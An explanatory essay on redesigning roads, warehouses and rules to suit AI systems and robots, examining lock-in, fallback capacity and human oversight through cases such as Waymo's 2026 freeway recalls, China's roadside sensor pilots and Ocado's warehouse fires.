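# Reshaping environments to suit AI systems, and the lock-in it creates

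## What does it mean to reshape an environment for a machine?

Environment redesign is the practice of changing a place, an interface, a document or a rule so that a machine can work with it. The household dishwasher is the standard example. Washing dishes by hand takes more skill than it seems to. A person has to handle wet glasses, feel for grease, decide how hard to scrub, and notice a sharp knife under the water in time. The engineers who developed the dishwasher built a waterproof box rather than a robot that could do all this. Racks in the box hold the plates in known positions, so simple machinery can clean them. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014) gives a rotating stick as an example of how simple that machinery can be.

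In *AI and the path to envelopment*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) imagines the alternative, a humanoid robot at the sink that takes an abrasive brush to a nonstick pan and mistakes a tablet computer for a plate. With a dishwasher, the owner makes such choices while loading it. The owner also learns to keep wooden boards and good knives out, so even this harmless machine requires a small adjustment.

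People now reshape much more than kitchens to suit machines. Road authorities paint lane markings that cameras can read. Warehouse operators close floors to people so that robots can move freely. Companies add separate interfaces to their websites for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, websites or tools. Legislators simplify laws so that software can apply them. Unlike a dishwasher, which affects only the household that chose to buy it, a redesigned road or benefits form affects many people who did not choose it, and undoing it may be slow and expensive. If undoing it becomes too expensive, people may no longer be able to correct the AI systems that depend on it.

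### Floridi's account of enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls environment redesign "enveloping", a term from robotics. Engineers call the space that an industrial arm bolted to a factory floor can reach its work envelope or reach envelope. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) extended the term to the surroundings that people build to suit a machine's limited abilities. A robot's reach depends on its geometry, whereas somebody has to decide to rebuild the surroundings and pay for it.

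Floridi begins by distinguishing two kinds of AI research. AI as engineering tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour by any means that work, while AI as cognitive science tries to produce intelligence itself. In 2011, Floridi judged the engineering a great success and the cognitive science "a dismal disappointment". Yet many people believed that a machine would need something like real intelligence to cope with surroundings that change unpredictably. Floridi thought this belief was a distraction. Researchers were failing to build machines that could handle the world as it was, but societies had spent decades adapting their surroundings to existing machines.

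Enveloping used to happen either within a product, such as a dishwasher or washing machine, or inside a factory. As Floridi wrote in the Financial Times, manufacturers build artificial environments around industrial robots rather than letting them loose in the world to build cars. In 2011, Floridi observed that the practice had spread outdoors. He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble because their surroundings had come to suit them.

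Floridi's keynote lecture *Enveloping the World: How Reality Is Becoming AI Friendly* (2013) extended the argument from robots to information technology in general. Its abstract describes a self-reinforcing trend, with more sensors, tags, documents and connected devices every day. It also identifies areas where the process had already gone far, including financial markets. All the relevant data there, and sometimes the only data, are machine-readable, which means that software can reliably extract their meaning without a person interpreting them. Programs decide and act on these data within fractions of a second, and a person who wanted to intervene would have no time to do so and no data they could read.

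Floridi later explained why enveloping works so well in his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where he distinguishes difficult tasks from complex ones. A difficult task, such as tying a shoelace, takes skill, while a complex task takes many steps or a lot of computation. Machines handle difficulty badly and complexity very well, so enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones. A dishwasher, for example, replaces the skill of washing by hand with a long programme of jets, temperatures and timings that takes no skill to carry out. The scholars who discuss the book in a Syndicate symposium treat this conversion as central to Floridi's view of where AI is heading.

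The 2011 piece is a short editorial, and it argues from examples. It contains no measurement of how much a given machine owed to its surroundings and how much to its own abilities. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* offers a notation that at least makes the question precise. Call the machine α and its environment E, and write C(α, E) for the intelligence that the machine displays there. For some other environment E′ the value will be different:

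C(α, E) ≠ C(α, E′)

A dishwasher scores well only inside its box. An engineer can raise a score by improving α, or somebody can raise it by changing E. In these terms, Floridi claims that much of the improvement credited to α up to 2011 came from changes to E. The same may or may not be true today, now that AI systems are far more capable.

Floridi worried that technologies might shape people's physical and conceptual surroundings and then oblige people to adjust, because adjusting is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". Convenience is enough to cause this, even if no machine has aims of its own, and Floridi was scornful of predictions that a super-intelligent AI would take over. Floridi's remedy was awareness and better design. People who see the process clearly can refuse its worst distortions, or knowingly accept a distortion that matters little or will last only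 until a better design arrives. Accepting a temporary distortion is sensible only if people can get out of it later.

### Four kinds of redesign

The most familiar kind of reshaping is changing physical space. A household that buys a robot vacuum soon lifts its cables off the floor, and may get rid of a sofa that sits too low for the machine to pass under.

One way to reshape a space for a machine is to add information the machine can read, leaving the rest of the space unchanged. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024) describes how Moxi, a robot that carries supplies in hospitals, could handle doors correctly once they had robot-readable stickers. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) calls this kind of change "terraforming" for robots and gives the example of beacons in a shopping mall that let drones and robots work out exactly where they are.

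Changing rules can make a task easier for software, much as flattening a floor makes movement easier for wheels. If a tax office replaces an allowance for "reasonable travel expenses" with a fixed sum per kilometre, software can calculate the amount by multiplication, without an official to judge what is reasonable. The legal philosopher Massimo Durante, in the Syndicate symposium, explains the difference between these kinds of rules by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess generate every legal move, and a player who is missing a knight can use a cork instead, because the piece is defined entirely by its rules. The rules of football forbid certain actions and otherwise leave players free to do as they like. Behaviour under chess-like rules is much easier to compute, simulate and predict. A legislator who rewrites a law for software makes some part of life more like chess, and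 people lose any options that the new rules do not provide for.

Keeping people out removes the least predictable part of most environments. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes dedicated lanes for automated vehicles as a form of enveloping. The review also warns that enveloping can be restrictive, and that nobody has yet shown it solves the ethical problems of connected devices.

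Real projects tend to mix these. Robbins outlines a complete envelope for driverless cars. Signs and lane lines would emit signals, so that a car could detect a stop sign even if mud or fog hid it from the cameras. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to stay off the road, and the cars would be unable to leave the zone. This envelope combines new equipment, information and rules with an exclusion, and some parts are harder to undo than others. Someone can peel off a sticker in seconds, but a ban on cycling lasts until an authority repeals it, and by then former cyclists may no longer own bicycles.

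### Lock-in, fallback and oversight

An imaginary hospital can illustrate several terms that recur in arguments about redesign. Suppose it puts stickers on its doors for one make of delivery robot. When it needs more robots, it will tend to buy a make that can read those stickers. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices change the cost or availability of later ones. Path dependence is common and often harmless.

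Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which leaving an arrangement costs so much that it persists even if a better one exists. Economists have modelled the process formally. Petrol cars, for example, rely on filling stations, refineries and trained mechanics, and a rival kind of car has to compete with all of them at once. The switching cost is the total cost of leaving, which for a hospital would include new equipment, retraining, disruption on the wards, penalties in the supplier's contract and perhaps a change in the law. Equipment is usually the easiest to price, so an estimate that covers only equipment will probably be too low.

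Fallback capacity is the amount of work that people can still do to an acceptable standard when the machine is unavailable. If the hospital still employs porters who know the building, a robot failure only slows work for an afternoon. If it dismissed the porters years ago and moved the storeroom to a place that only robots can reach conveniently, its emergency plan may not work in practice. Low fallback capacity tends to come with a high switching cost, since a hospital that cannot manage for a week without its robots will also find it hard to replace them.

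Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, correct it, limit it or stop it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a closely related term, control, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the hospital's scheduling software learns to maximise the number of deliveries per hour, and so leaves urgent trips to distant wards until last, it is misaligned even though each delivery goes to the right place. According to the glossary, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These do not always agree.

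Developers cannot guarantee alignment, so oversight has to catch what they miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including interruptibility and human oversight. Redesigning an environment for machines affects both. A hospital may have a working switch for turning off its robots, but its staff may not dare to use it because nobody is left who can do the robots' work.

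### Who the redesign serves

Redesign is not bad in itself. A dropped kerb helps a person in a wheelchair or a parent with a pram at least as much as it helps a delivery robot. Fresh lane paint is easier for both drivers and cameras to see. Robbins argues that an envelope can be a safeguard, since a machine confined to known conditions has fewer opportunities to do harm. The dishwasher also has the advantage of leaving the sink in place, so a household whose machine breaks down can wash up by hand the same evening.

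Other redesigns make a place worse for some of the people in it. Robbins gives two examples. If public money goes into equipping roads for driverless cars, people who cannot afford such a car may have to drive on the crumbling roads that are left. And if machines come to rely on sensors implanted in people, they will not detect anyone who refuses the implant for the sake of privacy. Both examples are hypothetical, and the implants are far from anything on the roads today. But they suggest a useful test, which is whether a redesign leaves people who do not use the machine better or worse off. Averages can hide this, because a redesign may save time for most people while shutting a few out altogether.

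In the Syndicate symposium, the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme makes the point more generally. On Blasimme's reading, enveloping includes restructuring whole industries and institutions, such as health care, and reforming ethical norms and regulation so that people trust decisions made by AI. Enveloping on that scale raises the question of whether its purpose is human wellbeing or whether people have become one more component to arrange. Floridi accepts the question and answers that we need better enveloping, with the emphasis on design. The 2013 lecture had already called for designs that reduce the harm to people. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves open who does the designing and what happens to people who find that an early design was a mistake.

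Three questions therefore apply to every case, whether it concerns roads, warehouses, software or paperwork. The first is who gains control. Floridi, replying to Durante, argues that whoever controls the rules that constitute a space also controls what people can experience in it, and that those in charge may be companies that answer to markets but not to voters. The second is who can take over when the machine stops or goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which society relies on AI so heavily that human control wears away, even if no AI system resists it. The third is what reversal would require in money, time and law, and who would bear the burden.

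Several cases that help answer these questions involve software with no AI in it. They are worth studying because their consequences are already known, whereas AI agents have been in wide use for only a short time and few organisations have yet tried to remove one from a workplace they rebuilt around it.

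## How have roads been changed for automated driving?

The smallest change to a road for automated cars is painting its lines wider. Larger changes include installing sensors and computers at the roadside, giving automated vehicles priority in a lane, and building them a separate road closed to human drivers. Wider lines remain useful to human drivers even if automated vehicles stop using the road, but a tunnel built for driverless freight carts probably wouldn't be.

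### Paint, signs and signals

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the United States standard for signs, signals and road markings in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to update the manual to provide for the safe testing of automated vehicles and their safe integration onto public streets. *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the FHWA rule that adopted the new edition, added a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. The edition took effect in January 2024. Congress also required a new edition every four years, which will give FHWA regular chances to revise its recommendations for automated vehicles.

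States publish their own versions. Wisconsin DOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* contains both chapters of Part 5. The first explains that driving software tolerates little variation in signs and markings because it has limited ability to fill gaps between cues. Where a lane line is worn, a person assumes that the lane continues, but software may lose track of it. Wisconsin DOT also lists difficulties with sign colours, paint contrast in different light, and temporary arrangements such as a worker directing traffic with a flag.

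The second chapter contains the remedies. California's transport department, Caltrans, has amended it slightly for the state's own edition, dated January 2026. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) recommends lane lines and edge lines at least six inches (15 centimetres) wide. Broken lines should have dashes and gaps of consistent length. Raised markers, the small bumps along some lane lines, should supplement the paint, not replace it. Chevrons should fill the wedge of pavement where an exit splits from the main road, to distinguish it from a travel lane. California also recommends dotted edge lines along all entrance and exit ramps, whereas Wisconsin recommends a dotted line past entrance ramps that have an acceleration lane.

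Caltrans recommends that agencies position traffic lights consistently along a corridor, although human drivers adapt easily when a light hangs over the road at one junction and stands on a post at the next. It also asks agencies to consider the refresh rate of LED signals, because an LED that looks steady to a person may be flickering many times a second, and a camera can capture it while it is dark. A round green light above a turn-only lane can also cause trouble, since software may not recognise that it governs the turn. For turns that must give way to oncoming traffic, Caltrans prefers a flashing yellow arrow.

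Very little of this is compulsory. In the manual, text headed "Standard" is binding, "Guidance" is recommended, and "Support" is explanatory. Nearly every request to agencies in Part 5 is guidance, and most of that guidance is weak. It applies to agencies "seeking to better accommodate" automated vehicles, and it asks them to consider a measure rather than adopt it. A county with no interest in driverless cars can keep its four-inch lines. Wisconsin DOT's text confirms that Part 5 does not oblige any agency to use its provisions.

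The only binding rule in Part 5 covers machine-readable codes on signs. If an agency adds a pattern for vehicles to scan, much as a phone scans a QR code, the pattern "shall not be visible to the human eye" and must not make the sign less clear to people. The rule does not require anyone to install such codes.

The rule keeps the codes hidden because a road sign covered in barcodes would be harder for people to read, and FHWA describes the whole manual as having a human-centred foundation. But hiding the codes also makes it harder for people to check what the machine reads. If a speed-limit sign shows 50 to drivers and its hidden code gives 40, nobody on the road will notice the mismatch. A police officer investigating a crash would need a scanner to find out what instruction the car had received. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing the codes and inspecting them routinely.

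The changes cost little by the standards of road building. FHWA put the quantifiable cost of the entire new edition at $59.7 million over ten years, and Part 5 is a minor piece of that edition. For most changes without a deadline, FHWA assumed that agencies would install the new kind of sign or marking when the old one wore out. A crew that has to repaint a line anyway can paint it six inches wide. Drivers don't lose anything from the changes either. Wisconsin DOT believes that well-maintained, conspicuous and uniform devices generally help both people and machines, though Part 5 doesn't quantify the benefit to either.

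### Clearer roadworks

Signs and markings are less uniform at roadworks. Lanes shift for a few weeks, old lines remain beside new ones, and contractors may space cones differently from job to job. Caltrans recommends consistent types, spacing and mounting heights for signs, and continuous markings at the start of the works and wherever a lane shifts. Cones and similar devices should be closer together or have wider reflective bands, so that sensors can detect them at night and in bad weather. A sign should mark the end of the works.

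When road crews grind off an old lane line, they often leave a scar that looks very like the line from some angles. Caltrans warns that software can misinterpret these scars and put the vehicle in the wrong place. It recommends removing obsolete markings as soon as practical on long projects.

Part 5 also mentions vehicle-to-infrastructure communication, in which equipment at a roadworks site alerts approaching vehicles by radio. The American manual presents this only as a possible complement to the car's own recognition of the site, just as the digital traffic orders Britain is introducing supplement the signs on the street. China has made vehicle-to-infrastructure communication the centre of a national programme.

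### China's vehicle-road-cloud integration

"Vehicle-road-cloud integration" is the Chinese government's name for a system in which cars receive information from sensors beside the road and from computers that serve the whole city. No camera on an approaching car can see a pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a parked bus, however good the car's software is, but a roadside sensor might.

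Cameras and radar on poles, sometimes with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), monitor the intersection from above. One of them can detect what is behind a bus. The traffic-light controller supplies data on which lights are green and when they will change.

A computer at or near the intersection then combines the feeds. It matches a shape in one camera to a radar echo from the same pedestrian, and estimates the pedestrian's position, speed and direction. It produces a short list of objects, which is much faster to transmit than video.

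A roadside unit, a radio beside the road, then broadcasts the list directly to nearby vehicles. The intersection also sends data to a cloud platform, where the city can combine it with data from other intersections. The cloud is too slow to warn vehicles about the pedestrian behind the bus, but it is useful for conditions that change over minutes, such as congestion or a closed road.

Finally, the car needs a compatible receiver for the message and software that matches the roadside computer's coordinates and clock to its own. It can then display a warning to the driver or pass the pedestrian's position to the automated driving system, which may brake. Delay matters at every stage, because a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay. An error of a metre or two in the reported position could place a pedestrian who is on the kerb in the traffic lane,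 or the reverse.

In July 2024 China's industry ministry and four other government bodies named 20 cities and groups of cities as pilots, to run until 2026. The ministry counted about 8,700 roadside units across the country that year. Beijing published a plan to spend about 9.94 billion yuan on equipping some 6,050 intersections, or roughly 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) each. The budget included networks and computing platforms, so the pole-mounted equipment alone would cost less. A city also has to clean, calibrate and eventually replace the equipment.

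Few cars could make use of the investment. In 2025 only about 4% of vehicles were able to use the system. The consequence is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of intersections with working equipment and *q* the share of cars able to receive its messages. If the equipped cars drive about as often through equipped intersections as other cars do, the share of all passages through an intersection in which the system can help is

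*p* × *q*

With *q* at 0.04, even a city that equipped every intersection would reach only 4% of passages, and one that equipped half would reach 2%.

Carmakers had understandable reasons to hold back. A receiver raises the price of every car, but the buyer benefits only where a city has installed roadside equipment and keeps it working. Cities bought from different suppliers, and a carmaker that sells nationally cannot easily tune its software to each one. Liability is also a problem. If a car hits somebody at a crossing that a roadside computer reported as empty, the carmaker may have to defend a decision based on data it did not produce.

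Probably the most important reason, though, is that carmakers still have to give each car a full set of sensors and capable software. The car has to drive safely on the many roads without roadside equipment, and at equipped intersections when the equipment fails. Once a carmaker has paid for the sensors and software, the roadside data is an extra, and its value falls as the car's own perception improves. The data remains somewhat useful because even a better camera cannot see through a bus.

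Cities and carmakers were each waiting for the other to act first. A city gains little from equipping intersections until cars can receive the signals, and a carmaker gains little from installing receivers until intersections transmit. The Chinese government tried to solve this by paying for the road equipment first. This may still work, since a rule requiring receivers in new cars would raise *q* within a few years. Until then, hardly any vehicle depends on the expensive redesign. That is a poor return on public money, but it also means a city could switch the equipment off with little effect on traffic.

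### A truck lane and a freight road in Japan

Japan has adapted roads for automated driving in response to a shortage of drivers. In April 2024 the government capped truck drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year to protect their health. It had estimated that, without countermeasures, the country would lack about a third of the freight capacity it needed by 2030. Long night runs between Tokyo and Osaka are among the hardest jobs to fill, and an expressway at night is comparatively simple to drive.

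In March 2025 the authorities opened a priority lane for automated trucks on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between service areas at Numazu and Hamamatsu. It operates from ten in the evening until five in the morning on weekdays. The asphalt is unchanged, so the redesign is partly a rule about how the lane is used during those hours. It also includes roadside sensors that measure gaps in the traffic so that a truck can merge from a service area, and the operator sends trucks advance notice of fallen objects and roadworks.

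The early trials kept a driver in the cab. The Japanese company T2 began carrying freight for paying customers between the Tokyo and Osaka regions in July 2025, also with a driver at the wheel, and aimed to operate without one from 2027. These runs show that automated trucks can do useful work on the route under supervision, but they do not yet relieve the driver shortage because each truck still needs a driver. It is also unclear from these runs how much the priority lane contributes. Measuring that would require comparing the same trucks at the same hours on stretches with and without the lane.

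The transport ministry's other project, the planned Autoflow Road, is much larger. It would carry freight about 500 kilometres between Tokyo and Osaka on automated carts that run day and night in a dedicated space. The ministry has considered putting the carts in the central reservation of existing expressways, along the shoulders, or in tunnels beneath. It hopes to open a first section by the mid-2030s, and it chose an unopened stretch of the Shin-Tomei Expressway to test the carts.

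A dedicated freight road would be an example of what Floridi calls enveloping, on the scale of a country. Carts of known size would move at known speeds, with no pedestrians or human drivers. It would also take freight off public roads, which could make them safer and quieter. A new tunnel takes no space that people already use, unlike the jaywalking rules that pushed pedestrians off American streets to make way for cars.

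The freight road would be much harder to abandon than the truck lane. If automated trucks disappoint, the expressway operator can remove the signs and open the lane to all traffic. A tunnel sized for small carts would be of little use to ordinary lorries, and by then warehouses would have moved to its terminals. The ministry would also commit itself to one cart and pallet design for decades, even though automated trucks on ordinary roads are improving. Testing on an unopened stretch of road before boring any tunnels is a sensible way to limit the risk.

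### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

The American approach is to redesign roads only lightly and rely mostly on the vehicle. The limits of this approach became clear in 2026 at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo's most public failure that year was on freeways, mainly because of roadworks. Many people had expected freeways to be the easiest roads to automate, since they have no pedestrians and few junctions.

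Waymo describes the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

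The company said the defect occurred because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 of its fifth-generation automated driving systems capable of driverless freeway trips. In the report NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo could describe the remedy only in general terms. By 2 July, when it amended the report, it had installed new software on every vehicle in driverless use. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and expanded the remote assistance that staff give to cars that have entered a construction zone.

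A recall of this kind is unusually easy because Waymo owns every affected vehicle. It had no other owners to notify and did not need to bring cars to a dealer. The fleet received the fix within two weeks. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

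The fix did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, it updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the new recall filing described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven cases.

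An order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barring driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways took effect on 11 November. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway-patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson said the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the repeated entries into zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV also noted that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

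Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, although California's order has no force in other states. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that update. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways at the end of the month.

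It is unclear whether following the roadworks guidance in Part 5 would have prevented these incidents. The guidance does address similar problems. In Phoenix the cars missed signs, and Caltrans recommends consistent signs. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, and Caltrans recommends closer spacing or wider reflective bands. But Waymo's report on the spring incidents does not describe how far apart the cones stood or whether the signs followed the guidance. Its explanation also leaves open whether the software failed to recognise a construction zone, in which case clearer markings might have helped, or recognised the zone but judged some other hazard to be worse, in which case the fault lay in the car's priorities.

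Another problem with Waymo cars suggests that markings may not be a reliable solution. American school buses use flashing red lights to signal other drivers to stop, and these lights are among the most standardised signals on the road. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was investigating Waymo cars for passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations happened after the company had said its software fix was in place.

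Roadworks that transmit their location would be a stronger form of redesign, because a car would not have to recognise them by sight. Waymo's summer measures to identify planned closures were a step in that direction. These measures depend on somebody recording each closure accurately and on time, which is hard when a crew moves its cones overnight. They would not help with the highway patrol on Interstate 280, since police cannot announce every traffic break in advance.

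Waymo's defenders can fairly cite the company's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban could be justified even if those figures are right, because an average over millions of miles does not measure the specific danger to a road crew standing behind a row of cones.

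The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has set no date. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still operate on ordinary streets. California could impose the ban without closing roads or leaving commuters without transport because it had not rebuilt its freeways around driverless cars and people were still driving on them.

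## What changes when a warehouse is built for robots?

A company can close its own warehouse floor to people whenever it likes, without the public authority it would take to close a freeway lane. Amazon has done this on the largest scale. In 2012 it paid $775 million for the robot maker Kiva Systems, and it has since built warehouses around Kiva's method, in which robots carry shelves to workers. The British online grocer Ocado went further and packed its stock into a solid block with no room for people inside.

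### Following one order

In a conventional warehouse, a phone charger sits on a fixed shelf in one of many aisles. When a customer orders it, a worker called a picker walks to the shelf, puts the charger in a cart and goes on to the next item on the list. Another worker packs the order. *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that Amazon's pickers used to walk 10 to 20 miles a day.

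In a robotic warehouse, the charger sits in a pod, a free-standing tower of fabric compartments. Software chooses a pod that holds a charger and assigns a robot to it. The robot is flat enough to drive under the pod, lift the whole thing and carry it to a workstation. Pods queue there so that the picker always has one to work on. The picker takes out the charger, scans it and drops it into a crate. The robot then carries the pod away.

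From there the order goes to packing, sorting and loading, as it would in the older building. Amazon has automated some of this too, with arms that lift parcels off conveyors and robots such as Proteus that move carts in areas where people work. But the robots have mainly removed the walking, and at most picking stations a person still has to recognise the charger and pick it up.

### How the closed floor works

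Hercules, the robot that carries most pods, finds its position by reading a grid of barcodes stuck to the floor. According to Amazon, a camera on the front lets it tell people, pods and other robots apart. Central planning software decides where each robot should go, and the robot controls its own movement along the way. Only authorised specialists may enter the area where the robots work.

The planning software treats the floor as a network of cells and has to keep thousands of robots from blocking one another. If one cell is out of use, many routes get longer and pods arrive late at the stations. Amazon has trained an AI model called DeepFleet on its robots' past movements and says it has made their travel 10% more efficient. Btw.media noted in a July 2026 analysis of Amazon's robots that the technical paper on DeepFleet tested how well the model predicts movements, not how much travel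 it saves.

Closing the floor makes small accidents harder to deal with. Anyone passing can pick up a fallen box in an ordinary aisle, but on a robot floor a trained worker has to put on a vest that signals to the robots and switch on an "access path". Robots then slow down or take another route, and any that come too close stop. According to Amazon, 25 to 30 people per shift wore these vests at one Californian site.

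A single breakdown can also take a large area out of service. Btw.media describes a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics on fallen products, spills, dirty barcodes and broken-down robots. To reach a failed robot safely, employees might have to close off much more of the floor than the robot occupied, which blocked busy lanes and left pickers idle. Amazon has people who can step in. On a tour of a Tennessee warehouse, Del Rey saw a worker steer a stopped robot with a joystick. The tour had started late because one of the robotic systems was down.

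### Ocado's grid

Ocado stores groceries in bins stacked in columns, with the columns packed side by side. Robots run on rails across the top. To fetch a bin, a robot stops above the column and lifts the bin out. If the bin is several layers down, robots first have to move the bins above it elsewhere.

Ocado first used this design at Andover in southern England. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two grids there, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. The robots could travel at four metres a second and fill a typical order in about five minutes, according to IFSEC Global, a fire and security publication. Ocado also sold the system to other grocers, including the American chain Kroger, which has since closed some of its Ocado sites.

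When the robots in a grid warehouse stop, people can reach very little of the stock. A pod warehouse at least has a floor to walk on, but a technician on top of a grid could reach only the top bin in each column.

### Two warehouse fires

At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, an electrical fault occurred while a robot was charging at Andover, and the robot's plastic lid caught fire. The system that samples the air for smoke failed to raise the alarm. An engineer noticed the fire at 02:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started.

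By then the fire was deep inside the grid. A conventional warehouse has aisles that separate the racks and let people in, but the grid was one dense mass of fuel. Retail Week reported that the county's chief fire officer told the BBC "this building is not meant for humans". Crews had to cut holes in the roof. They fought the fire for four days with help from six other fire services, and the building was a total loss.

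The Andover warehouse had handled more than 30,000 orders a week, about a tenth of Ocado's capacity. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) put the cost at £100 million and reported that Ocado planned to cut 400 jobs. The grid was only partly to blame. The fire authority stressed the failed detector, the late call and the five minutes without sprinklers, any of which could make a fire worse in an ordinary warehouse. Its follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that, given those factors, no firefighting method could have saved the building.

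Ocado then removed the plastic lids from its robots and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors. These changes were in place when three robots collided on the grid at Erith in south-east London on 16 July 2021 and started another fire. This time the sprinklers worked, and the damage covered less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021).

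A minor collision started a fire that stopped an entire Ocado warehouse. About 800 staff evacuated, and around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to control it, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders or send them to other warehouses, The Grocer reported. Robots on a shared grid cannot easily work around a burning section, and people cannot work in the rest of the building while firefighters are in it.

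### Amazon's fleet and the Shreveport warehouse

Amazon installed its millionth robot in June 2025. Most of its robots carry things. In October 2026 it still had only a few thousand robotic arms that handle goods or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), although it planned to more than double that number during the year. Amazon also states that robots help with 75% of customer orders, but this includes orders for which a robot only brought the pod and a person did everything else.

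The most advanced of the arms, Vulcan, has a sense of touch and takes items from the highest and lowest compartments of a pod, which are the hardest for people to reach. Amazon's researchers tested it in a working warehouse between January and March 2025, where the software assigned it 6,561 requests. Vulcan attempted 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of the requests. People at manual stations handled the rest. Declining doubtful picks is good engineering, but it means the building still needs people who can take over at short notice.

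Amazon opened its model for future warehouses in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. The site covers more than three million square feet and combines eight robotic systems. Its central system, Sequoia, is a multilevel storage system in which robots retrieve containers of goods and bring them to workers at a height between mid-thigh and mid-chest, so nobody has to climb or squat. It can hold more than 30 million items.

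Amazon can drop one machine much more easily than it can put fixed shelves and aisles back into a building like Shreveport. It introduced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025 and was no longer using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### The hiring plans and Amazon's reply

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, apicciano's repost of an October 2025 New York Times article, gives figures from internal Amazon documents. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item, and more than 600,000 by 2033. Amazon expected to sell twice as many products by 2033, so these are jobs it would otherwise have had to create, not layoffs from its US workforce of almost 1.2 million.

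The documents give more detail about individual sites. Shreveport employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have needed without automation, and the team expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. At an existing warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, with roughly 4,000 workers, the team projected that a refit would let the site process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. With 1,200 fewer, the site would process about 57% more items per worker.

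Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. It also said that the final headcount at Stone Mountain could change and that some sites would have more employees after a refit.

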